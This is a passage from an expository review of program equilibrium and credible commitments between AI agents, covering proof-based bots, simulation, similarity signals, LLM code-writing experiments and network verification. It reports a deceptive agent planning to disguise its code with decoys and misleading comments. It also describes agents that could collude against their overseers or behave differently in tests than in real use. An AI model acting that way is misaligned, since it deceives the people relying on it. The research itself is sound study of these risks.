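Looser tests of the text can be worse. In online tournaments of such programs, some entrants searched the opponent's code for a particular word or phrase and cooperated if they found it. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalled that the winner of one early tournament contained the words these entrants looked for but defected.

A player cares about what the other program does, whatever its text looks like. A program can run the other program and copy its move, which works if only one side does it. If both do, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever produces a move. Researchers have found two ways to avoid this loop. A program can reason about the other without running it, or run it with a small chance of stopping at each step.

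### Looking for a proof of cooperation

Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

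When FairBot meets a copy of itself, both programs find a proof that the other will cooperate, and so both cooperate. This outcome is much harder to foresee, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with that rule. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent predicted that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

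The explanation is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. The notation □*P* means "there is a proof of *P*". The theorem is that if the axioms prove □*P* → *P*, they also prove *P*. The axioms cannot prove □*P* → *P* for every statement, even though a proof of something ought to make it true, because they would then prove their own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible. For the two FairBots, the programs' own code makes the condition provable.

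Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument runs as follows:

1. FairBot's code gives □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*, because each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*.
3. So if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, both programs cooperate, which makes "*A* and *B*" true.
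4. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" therefore has a proof.
5. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Step 4 relies on Löb's theorem, which holds for the following reason. Let *P* stand for "both programs cooperate". Logicians can construct a self-referential sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, then *P*". Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so we can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Combining that proof with the proof of Ψ gives a proof of *P*, and by step 3, *P* is true if it has a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, then *P*. That conclusion is Ψ itself, so we have proved Ψ. Since Ψ now has a proof, *P* follows. The argument never runs either program, so it avoids the infinite loop.

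Critch and colleagues give an analogy with two institutions. Each has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, and each has inspected the other's rules and staff. They then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. Both institutions can read the document and see that their policies make the prediction come true, even though the document enforces nothing.

The same reasoning can also lead programs to defect. Suppose a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Critch and colleagues proved that two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. This happens because Löb's theorem supplies a proof of whatever outcome the programs search for, and these programs search for defection. A designer therefore has to make the programs search for a proof of the desired outcome.

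FairBot also avoids the weakness of the copy test. Changing a comment does not affect what a program does, so it does not affect what others can prove about it. Barasz and colleagues showed that two versions of FairBot can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they use different axioms.

### What a limit on proof length changes

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch and colleagues studied DUPOC(*k*), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which tries every proof of up to *k* characters. It always stops and can't be exploited. It cooperates with a copy of itself if *k* is large enough, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length. Two DUPOC players with different limits also cooperate if both limits are high enough.

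If the limit on proof length is too low, DUPOC misses the proof that the other program will cooperate, so it defects and both players lose the gains from cooperation. A low limit also makes CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, easy to exploit. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the other's defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

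Searching for a proof is also slow if a program tries strings in alphabetical order, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. This shortcut depends on the programmers having prepared for each other, though, and Critch and colleagues left open how much two programs can differ before an ordinary computer can no longer find the proof.

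DUPOC cooperates only if it can find a short proof that the other program will cooperate. A program written to cooperate can still meet defection if its code is so tangled that no short proof exists. This is a serious obstacle for language model agents because, as Cooper and colleagues note, proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Randomness is less of a problem. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other program cooperates with at least that probability. Two copies of this variant both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, which is 90 per cent when *q* is 0.95.

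Even specialists find it hard to predict what these short programs do. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) wrote out the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They specified exactly which axioms to use and how to measure a proof's length. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove.

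Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, and a later result settles it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other. Duclaux and colleagues set up the axioms so that the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two proof searches therefore either both succeed or both fail, and in either case the programs make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. With the payoffs used here, DUPOC earns 5 and CUPOD earns 0.

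The Lean work also corrected a mistake. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects", and had stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a high enough limit, this program defects against every program, so a firm that used the rule to protect itself from exploitation would have built an agent that never cooperates. In formal logic, "if *X*, then *Y*" counts as true whenever *X* is false, so if the program defects, "if I cooperate, the other program defects" is true whatever the other program does. A proof that the program defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

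The outcomes of some pairings remain undecided. If a program cooperates only because its search found nothing, another program can verify that cooperation only by proving that the search failed, and such a proof may be longer than the limit allows. Duclaux and colleagues traced these cases to an open question about how long a proof must be to show that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from the axioms.

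This open question affects PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to improve on FairBot. FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, and so earns 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. To avoid this, PrudentBot cooperates only if it also finds a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. When its proof searches are unlimited and the added check uses stronger axioms, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. When one limit covers both searches, whether PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself depends on the answer to that question.

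### Simulating the other program

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler method that needs no logic. The program cooperates immediately with a small probability *e*. Otherwise it gives its own code to the other program as input, runs that program, and copies the resulting move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

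If two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. Each step has a chance *e* of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain always cooperates, and each program before it copies that move. The average number of simulations is (1 − *e*)/*e*, or 19 when *e* is 0.05.

Could a player do better by submitting something else? Whatever program the player submits, it cooperates with some probability *q* when it receives the simulating program as input. It gets the same input in the simulation and in the real game, so *q* is the same in both. The simulating program therefore cooperates with probability

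*c* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*.

If the program draws fresh random numbers each time it runs, the two moves are independent. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player earns on average

3*qc* + 5(1 − *q*)*c* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) = 1 + 4*c* − *q* − *qc*.

Substituting for *c* gives

1 + 4*e* + (3 − 5*e*)*q* − (1 − *e*)*q*².

At *q* = 1 this equals 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. The curve bends downwards and its slope at *q* = 1 is 1 − 3*e*, so full cooperation is the best choice exactly when *e* is at most 1/3. When *e* is 0.05, a player who always defects earns 1.2 and one who cooperates half the time earns about 2.34. When *e* is 0.4, cooperating five times in six earns slightly more than 3, because the simulating program too often cooperates without running a simulation.

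Within the permitted range, a larger *e* saves computation but weakens the incentive to cooperate. At *e* = 1/3, the programs need only two simulations on average, but a player who defects 10 per cent of the time loses less than 0.01. At *e* = 0.05, the same player loses about 0.09. If each simulation requires running a large model, the extra simulations needed at a smaller *e* could be expensive. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggested that a good compiler could recognise a familiar opponent and skip the repeated simulation.

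Simulation works on programs that nobody can interpret, which makes it a better fit for neural networks than proof search. Simulating programs can also cooperate with proof-based ones. For example, a simple proof-based program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". This is easy to prove about a simulating program, which either cooperates at once or copies its opponent, so both programs cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* covers such mixed pairs.

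Like FairBot, the simulating program cooperates with unconditional cooperators. If the other program was just badly written, it misses money it could have won by defecting, but Oesterheld told Filan that an apparently naive program might be bait. A player could choose at random from a series of programs in which the first always cooperates and each later one cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the one before it. The second program would then defect against any opponent that exploits the first.

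The method breaks down when there are more than two players. With three, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2(1 − *e*) new ones on average. When *e* is 0.05, that is 1.9, and the number of simulations grows without end. Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent doesn't always help. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which one player has to punish whichever of the other two defects. If the simulation shows player 2 defecting, player 2 may just be responding to a defection by player 3, and the punisher can't tell which of them to punish.

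They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program stops and acts at once if the first number is below *e*. Otherwise it removes that number and passes the rest of the sequence to every program it simulates. All the simulations use the same numbers, so they stop at the same point, and a program can safely run several of them. It can also remove more numbers to simulate earlier "rounds" and determine which program defected first.

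### Which outcomes programs can support

Tennenholtz proved that program games have a great many equilibria, a type of result that game theorists call a folk theorem. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce those payoffs with some choice of strategies and each player gets at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can secure when the others choose strategies to hurt them as much as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, which a player can always get by defecting.

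The proof extends the copy test. Each program contains the agreed strategy and a punishment. It follows the strategy if the other player has submitted the agreed program, and otherwise carries out the punishment. No player gains by submitting a different program as long as the agreed payoff is at least as good as the payoff from being punished.

Programs that simulate each other can achieve nearly every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem if they share random numbers. Cooper and colleagues proved that their programs can then support every achievable set of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than its minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can support all the outcomes in the theorem, and exactly which ones are out of reach is still unknown.

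The theorem allows mutual cooperation, but it also allows many unfair outcomes. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of one player who always cooperates while the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the full cooperator earns 1.8 and the other earns 3.8. The full cooperator would like to defect more often, but submitting any other program makes the other player defect permanently, which leaves a payoff of at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since a player facing an unconditional defector can do no better than defect.

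The trust game between the buyer and the supplier has the same problem. The supplier could publish a program that keeps its promise half the time if the buyer's program always relies on it, and never keeps it otherwise. If the buyer accepted, it would earn 5 on average and the supplier would earn 15. If it refused, it would earn at most 4. Each would have earned 10 under the fair arrangement. The threat works because the supplier's commitment is perfectly credible. Perfect visibility therefore makes it possible to enforce a deal that one side has skewed in its own favour, as well as a fair one.

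The folk theorem does not identify which equilibrium the players will choose. It also assumes that they know each other's payoffs, but firms negotiating through agents often do not. Duclaux and colleagues studied the choice of equilibrium in a small simulated population of eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, where programs that earned more became more common. The game had equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and full defection, but every simulation ended in full cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chose DUPOC at least one time in nine.

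This result is encouraging, though the outcomes of two pairings in the simulation depend on the open question about proof length. Under the opposite assumption about those outcomes, 95.9 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. More importantly, none of the eight programs was designed to use threats to enforce an unequal split, so the simulation could not show whether such programs would take over a population.

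### Seeing only part of the other program

Firms rarely show each other their complete code. Trading firms already let their programs deal with one another, but they keep the programs secret because competitors would profit from reading them, as Oesterheld pointed out to Filan. It is also difficult in practice for one neural network to read another of the same size, because it would need an input at least as large as itself, and most successful models are far larger than their inputs.

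Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, asked how much cooperation is possible if each program sees only a single number measuring how different the two programs are. The number might come from a trusted third party, or from evidence that both programs share a code base. The idea builds on an old argument that a rational player should cooperate with someone who reasons the same way, because both will make the same choice.

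In the simplest example, each player picks a threshold and is then told the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. A player cooperates if this reported difference is no greater than their own threshold. If both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both always cooperate. If one player lowers their threshold by a small amount *d*, that player defects with probability 2*d*, where *d* comes from the lower threshold and another *d* from the larger gap. The larger gap also makes the other player defect with probability *d*.

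In the example, defecting gives a player 1 and cooperating gives the other player 3. A player who lowers the threshold gains 2*d* and loses 3*d*, so keeping the threshold at 1 is better. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 instead of 1. The average payoff becomes 3 + *d* − 2*d*², so the player benefits from lowering the threshold slightly. Cooperation would return only if the measure counted the gap at least twice as heavily. A similarity score that supports cooperation in one deal may therefore not be sensitive enough to support it in another.

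Oesterheld and colleagues proved a folk theorem for this setting too. Every outcome that gives each player at least the minimax payoff is an equilibrium outcome under some measure of difference. They also showed that a sensible measure can rule out the unfair equilibria. This result covers symmetric games in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. The measure must treat both players alike, be lowest for identical programs, and meet a condition on what large differences may reveal. An equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff if no achievable outcome would improve one player's payoff without hurting the other. If the payoffs were unequal, the player getting less could do better by copying the other's program.

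The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way in a more complex version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection gave each −5. When the networks took turns learning the best response to each other from a random start, they generally ended in mutual defection. The researchers then tried training each network beforehand to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. These networks cooperated almost fully at first, but less as they adapted to each other. In the end, 26 of 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all the runs was about −2.77.

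Duclaux and colleagues developed a more general model of partial transparency. They are concerned that AI agents assigned to check each other could collude against the people relying on them. In their model, each program receives a list of the programs the other player might have submitted, with a probability for each. It cooperates if the programs it is willing to cooperate with have a combined probability above a set level, which the researchers call its caution. Transparency runs from 0, where the list reveals nothing about the opponent, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly.

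Using the same eight programs, they raised transparency in steps of 0.01, looked for equilibria at each step, and found that full cooperation appeared suddenly. With caution at 0.8 and a signal based on how differently programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5 the threshold was only 0.14, or 0.07 when the signal compared the programs' code instead of their behaviour. For programs that demanded certainty, the threshold was full transparency. At a few low levels of transparency the populations cycled without settling. These thresholds assume one answer to the open question about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold.

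DUPOC can't be exploited because it reads its opponent's full code and cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Partial visibility weakens this protection, because a program that acts on a probability may cooperate with a defector that resembles a cooperator.

A signal's usefulness depends on what it reveals as well as how much. Duclaux and colleagues proved that partial transparency achieves nothing if both players can always replace the program they submitted with one that looks the same to the other side and makes any move they like. The only outcomes of pure-strategy equilibria are then those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an agent without seeing inside it has the same weakness. A buyer may test a supplier's agent on a thousand practice orders, but if the agent can tell practice orders from real ones,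 the supplier can make it pass every test and still break its promise on a real order.

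## Language models that write and read strategies

The programs in the theory are short, and anyone who has their text can try to work out what they will do. A language model's weights are not readable in this way. They are too large for a similar network to take as input, and Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that the weights have no fixed meaning. Reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights but not the behaviour, so two networks that act alike can have very different lists of weights.

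One way around this is to have the model write a short program that acts in its place. The delivery agent might write thirty lines of Python that determine whether the truck leaves on Thursday, and the purchasing agent could read them before it cancels the backup order. This helps only if models can write such programs and understand each other's.

### Predicting behaviour from code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can understand strategies written as code. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each 23 to 278 lines long. Given a program's code, a model must predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to determine the correct answers.

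The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. Always giving the more common of the two answers would have scored at least 50 per cent. To check that o4-mini wasn't just recognising famous strategies, the researchers deleted all comments and replaced the programs' names with meaningless labels, and it scored 88.0 per cent. When they replaced every name in the code, including variables and functions, with a random string, it still scored 84.2 per cent, so it was mostly following the logic. Reasoning before answering greatly improved weaker models' scores. Mistral Small, an open model, went from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

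Models did significantly worse on the 85 programs that use random numbers. Some of that shortfall may be unavoidable, because even a perfect reader could not always predict the result of a particular run. For example, a program that has a 10 per cent chance of defecting in each round gets through ten rounds without defecting in about 35 per cent of runs.

If half of all suppliers' programs keep their promise, and a model is 88 per cent accurate both on those that do and on those that don't, then its predictions that a program will deliver are right 88 per cent of the time. That is enough for the buyer in the original trust game, who needs a probability of 50 per cent, but slightly too low for the buyer whose production line would stop, who needs 90 per cent.

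For SPARC's question, though, a buyer who has the code can do better by running it than by reading it. A program that doesn't use random numbers makes the same moves every time against the same opponent, so one run shows what it will do. Reading becomes necessary when there are too many possible inputs to try, or when the program's behaviour depends on the code of the program it meets. SPARC doesn't cover this last case because its opponent is fixed. SPARC's programs also come from a public research library, whereas a supplier could write code to mislead the buyer.

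### Programs rewritten after every match

In the second part of the study, agents running on Kimi-K2, an open model, wrote programs to play against each other. Each agent described a strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into Python. The two programs played a match, and each agent saw the result and the other's code before writing its next program. Each run had ten matches, and the researchers did ten runs for each pairing.

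One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a small grid and collect coins of both colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so a cooperative player leaves those coins alone.

Each agent had one of three objectives. Selfish agents were told to maximise their own score. Cooperative agents were told to do the same without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents were told they could mislead the opponent, including through the way their code looked.

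Agents of all three types generally scored highest against cooperative opponents. Selfish and deceptive agents took only moderate advantage of cooperative ones, and deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Selfish agents did best in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the purpose of each new program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they regularly wrote code that seemed designed to mislead. Selfish agents mixed attack and defence.

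Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population that began with equal shares of the three types, in which types that earned more than average became more common. The selfish type took over completely in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. The paper calls these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The approximation is loose, because a program equilibrium has to withstand every possible program, while these populations only had to withstand agents with two other prompts.

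The agents also had less information than the theory assumes. When Kimi-K2 wrote a program, it saw the code its opponent had used in the last match, which the opponent was about to replace. GPT-4o judged that only 9.9 per cent of programs after the first match showed no reaction to the opponent's previous code, so the opponent's next program probably differed from the one the agent had studied. Each program received the opponent's current code once the match began, but it was a short script that could examine that code only with ordinary Python tools, without the model's ability to understand it.

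The scripts' use of the opponent's code peaked in the first match and then fell sharply, as agents relied on the history of play instead. Programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma also became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which does not need the opponent's code because it can punish a defection in the next round. The cooperation in these games may therefore come more from repeated play than from commitments that opponents can read.

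In one run of the Coin Game, a deceptive agent playing blue tried to hide what its program did. It had noticed that red followed a simple greedy rule, and it planned to simulate red's next move and choose the best reply. To disguise this, it planned to use a decoy function, dull names for the important parts and a comment describing the method as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". But the instructions for the coding step banned comments and the finished program had no decoy, so anyone who read it could see the simulation.

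The program also had two unintended weaknesses. It relied on a copy of red's old rule and never checked red's current code, so it would have made bad predictions if red had changed its rule. It also mixed up the two coins when predicting red's move, so it expected red to prefer the blue one. If the program had been a lasting commitment, blue's principal could not have corrected the error.

A smaller experiment tested whether programs could recognise a suitable partner without being exact copies. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs designed to cooperate if the other's code looked similar enough. Over ten 20-round games, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again 305 of 306 times. This approach is much more robust than the copy test. However, the prompt suggested methods such as counting how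 often "DEFECT" appears in the code, which is the kind of clue that a defector exploited in an early tournament.

### Newer models and larger groups

Experiments in 2026 used newer models but changed the set-up too much to count as replications. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for three group games. As in the earlier study, the models wrote each strategy in ordinary language first and then in Python. Half of the prompts asked for strategies that served the group, and half asked for selfish ones. The programs could see how many players had cooperated in earlier rounds but could not read each other's code.

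These programs were simple enough that the researchers could run each one on all 5,461 possible histories of the other players' moves in a four-player game of up to seven rounds. A language model that reads free text has far too many possible inputs to test this way. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) used the same two-step method, and its strategies were few enough for people to check by hand.

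Being able to inspect a strategy doesn't ensure that anyone will choose a good one. Willis and colleagues discarded programs that crashed but kept those whose logic was wrong, because they wanted to measure what models produce. They also simulated users who copied the models and attitudes that earned other users more. In groups of 64, 81 to 91 per cent of users ended up with selfish strategies, depending on the game. Total payoffs fell to between 4 and 23 per cent of the way from the worst possible total to the best. Groups of four did better, reaching 57 to 91 per cent.

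### A model as interpreter of the other side's code

The short scripts in the Coin Game could receive the opponent's current code but do little with it. Lin and colleagues propose having a language model read the code instead, as an approximate interpreter. No general method can prove what an arbitrary program will do, but a model can often work out what a particular program is for, even if it is written in an unusual way.

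Their procedure holds one player's program fixed while a model, o4-mini in their tests, writes a program to play against it. The model then receives any error messages and the payoffs, revises its program and tries again. After several attempts, the players swap roles. In three small games where both players always get the same payoff, the programs reached the best outcome almost immediately. They did much worse in a game where two agents must meet on a grid to collect food together. Performance in that game varied widely and declined in the later steps, so the procedure had to go back to the best pair of programs it had found.

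Both players wanted the same outcome in all these games. Lin and colleagues say that sharing code this way makes sense where nobody has an incentive to deceive, which excludes most cases where a buyer needs a commitment. The finished programs also can't make conditional commitments, which require responding to the other side's strategy at the moment of action. The model reads the opponent's code while writing, but the program it produces doesn't receive that code and so can't react if it changes. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to such a program is always to defect, so repeating the procedure would lead to mutual defection.

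### Strategies in ordinary language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) adapts the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has to accept the result. Each player submits a short document describing how it would decide. As part of the game, a language model reads both documents and applies the dictator's to the recipient, so a strategy can depend on what the other player has written.

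The dictator has 60 units and can share them equally or take everything. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and sets the value of an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*). Sharing is then worth 3.43 to each player, while taking is worth 4.11 to the dictator and nothing to the recipient. By sharing, the dictator loses 0.68 and the recipient gains 3.43, about five times as much.

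Each of nine strategies played against all nine, including itself, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the interpreter. The table shows how many times out of nine each strategy shared, and how many times it received a share.

| Strategy | Rule for the dictator | Shared | Received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but take from the selfish and from anyone who shares with them | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
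| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with those who reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with those who seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Share if the recipient's choices depend in a complex way on whom it meets | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
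| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Always taking came last because it announced that it would take, so only Generous shared with it. For each of the bottom six strategies, some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. This was not true of Mirror, Cooperation coalition or Chivalry.

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry took from each other, although both documents were public and both favoured cooperation, because they had incompatible rules about Generous. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous for supporting the selfish, and Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous. When Glass simulated strong selection, about 80 per cent of random starting populations ended with Cooperation coalition among the survivors and Generous almost extinct. The rest ended with Chivalry and Generous surviving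 and Cooperation coalition almost extinct.

Cooperation also depends on how the firms are assumed to value units. If a firm values every unit equally, sharing just moves 30 units from the dictator to the recipient. When two such firms each act as dictator once, each ends up with 60 units whether both share or both take, so neither gains from a mutual commitment to share.

### When the interpreter misreads a clause

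A player can lose money when others misread its document. If the interpreter wrongly classes a recipient as uncooperative, the recipient loses 3.43, whereas a dictator that shares by mistake loses only 0.68. An author should therefore care more about how others will read the document than about getting its own decisions exactly right.

To see how much the choice of interpreter matters, Glass had two other models judge the same 81 pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78. The disagreements were all about borderline classifications, such as whether Conditional cooperator and Chivalry count as cooperative by each other's standards. If the interpreter had ruled that Conditional cooperator should take from Chivalry, that one decision would have dropped Chivalry from third place to sixth. Claude Fable 5's safety filters also wrongly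 blocked eight pairings that involved Chivalry, so an older model judged them instead.

Some clauses don't have a single correct reading. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, each document makes sharing depend on whether the other would share, so mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with the documents. Löb's theorem resolves a similar circularity for FairBot in favour of cooperation, but no theorem does this for Mirror. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing because it took the strategy to be cooperative in spirit, like tit for tat. Glass argues that this is probably what the author intended, but that an interpreter with a different disposition could choose taking without violating either document.

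A document of this kind therefore commits its author only when paired with a particular model that interprets it. If the supplier can change the model that reads its document, or the developer updates that model, the same text may lead to a different act. The nine documents were also honest attempts at a strategy, but a hostile author could include text meant to manipulate the model.

Glass calls the program "vestigial" once a language model does the reading, because a player could simply submit a program that asks a model to analyse the opponent. The model does supply the understanding in that case. But code that uses no randomness or outside services gives the same result whoever runs it, so both sides can check in advance what it will do with a given input. If the strategy is a document instead, they also have to agree on who will read it.

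### The author is still free

In all of these experiments, neutral software collected the strategies and carried out the moves. A model could not change its strategy during a match, but it could afterward, and Kimi-K2 wrote a new program nine times in every run.

A real supplier usually runs its own programs. Suppose its delivery agent publishes one that sends the truck on Thursday whatever other offers arrive. The program rules out a change of mind only within its own code, which leaves the supplier and its agent several ways out:

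- They can delay submitting the program until they know whether a better offer has come.
- They can replace it after the buyer has read it.
- They can leave it running and email the driver to stay at home.
- They can feed it false information, for example by recording that the truck has broken down.

In the trust game, any of these would be worth 10 to the supplier once the buyer relied on the promise. To prevent them, the two sides need a deadline after which neither can change its program, and that program alone must control the truck. Information about the truck must come from a source the supplier doesn't control. The buyer also needs evidence that the published program is the one running, which requires a separate technical mechanism.

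If these conditions hold, the buyer can rely on the supplier's program without knowing what instructions the supplier's model received or whether the model meant what it said, which it could not do with a spoken promise. The program binds the agent that submits it to the same acts whether that agent is honest or deceptive.

### What fits in a program

A short program works best when its conditions are available as data and the required action is clear. "Dispatch the truck at seven on Thursday if it is loaded and the buyer has not pressed cancel" is easy to write as code, and so is a $16,000 limit on the price of a house. It is much harder to write code that decides whether a substitute part is good enough, or whether "we may not need these after all" counts as a cancellation.

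Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied how language model agents work together when they have not agreed on a method. Some models chose each action during the game, while others wrote a complete strategy as code before it began. None of these programs had access to another's code.

In the game Hint-Guess, success depends on inferring what a partner means, for example by assuming that a partner who meant something else would have given a different hint. Models that acted move by move performed about as well as people had in an earlier study. Leading models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote programs to play the game, but these programs did badly. They sorted the options alphabetically or relied on their position, and none captured the inferences that people use. Hayler and colleagues caution that the two settings are not directly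 comparable, but they found the programs markedly more likely to depend on arbitrary conventions. When they added general advice on coordination to the prompt, the models changed their programs but rarely covered the unusual cases.

Choosing actions during play did not solve every problem. In another game, one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal which it is to the other by switching a light on or off. Some programs used "on" for cat and others used "off", and both players lost 10 points when the guess was wrong. The first player could instead have given up 5 points to show the animal directly, which would have guaranteed a total of 5. Models that chose their actions during play often made the same mistake. Publishing the programs would have exposed the mismatch before anyone lost points, so even a clumsy program can be useful if the other side can read it.

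The supplier could split the delivery promise between a program that controls the dispatch and a model that decides only whether a message from the buyer amounts to a cancellation. The buyer would then have to trust the model's judgement only on that question. Letting the program decide this too would make the promise firmer but less flexible. The truck might then leave on Thursday for a warehouse that had burned down the day before, because nobody had thought to write a rule for that case.

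## Bounds on what a model will output

If a language model decides whether a message from the buyer counts as a cancellation, the delivery depends on the model's learned policy. The supplier could freeze the model's weights, but the buyer still wouldn't know what the model would do. For some small neural networks, software can prove that every input in a given region leads to an acceptable output. For language models, researchers can so far only bound the chance of a bad response to a particular prompt, or estimate from tests how often a model fails.

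### Proofs about small networks

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given region. For example, an engineer may want to show that an image classifier gives the same answer when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range. The verifier proves this, finds a changed image that gets a different answer, or runs out of time.

A tiny network shows how such a proof works. It has one input *x* between −1 and 1. Two hidden units compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and the output *y* is their sum. The verifier must show that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The crudest method computes an interval containing each unit's possible values, layer by layer. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The true maximum is 1 because the two units are never positive together, but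 the method misses this because it bounds each unit separately.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on *x* by bounding the unit with a straight line in *x*. For *x* between −1 and 1, max(0, *x*) is at most (1 + *x*)/2 and max(0, −*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines shows that the sum of the units, *y*, is at most 1 for every input in the range. In deeper networks the lines fit less well, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as *x* ≥ 0 and *x* < 0, and bounds each case separately.

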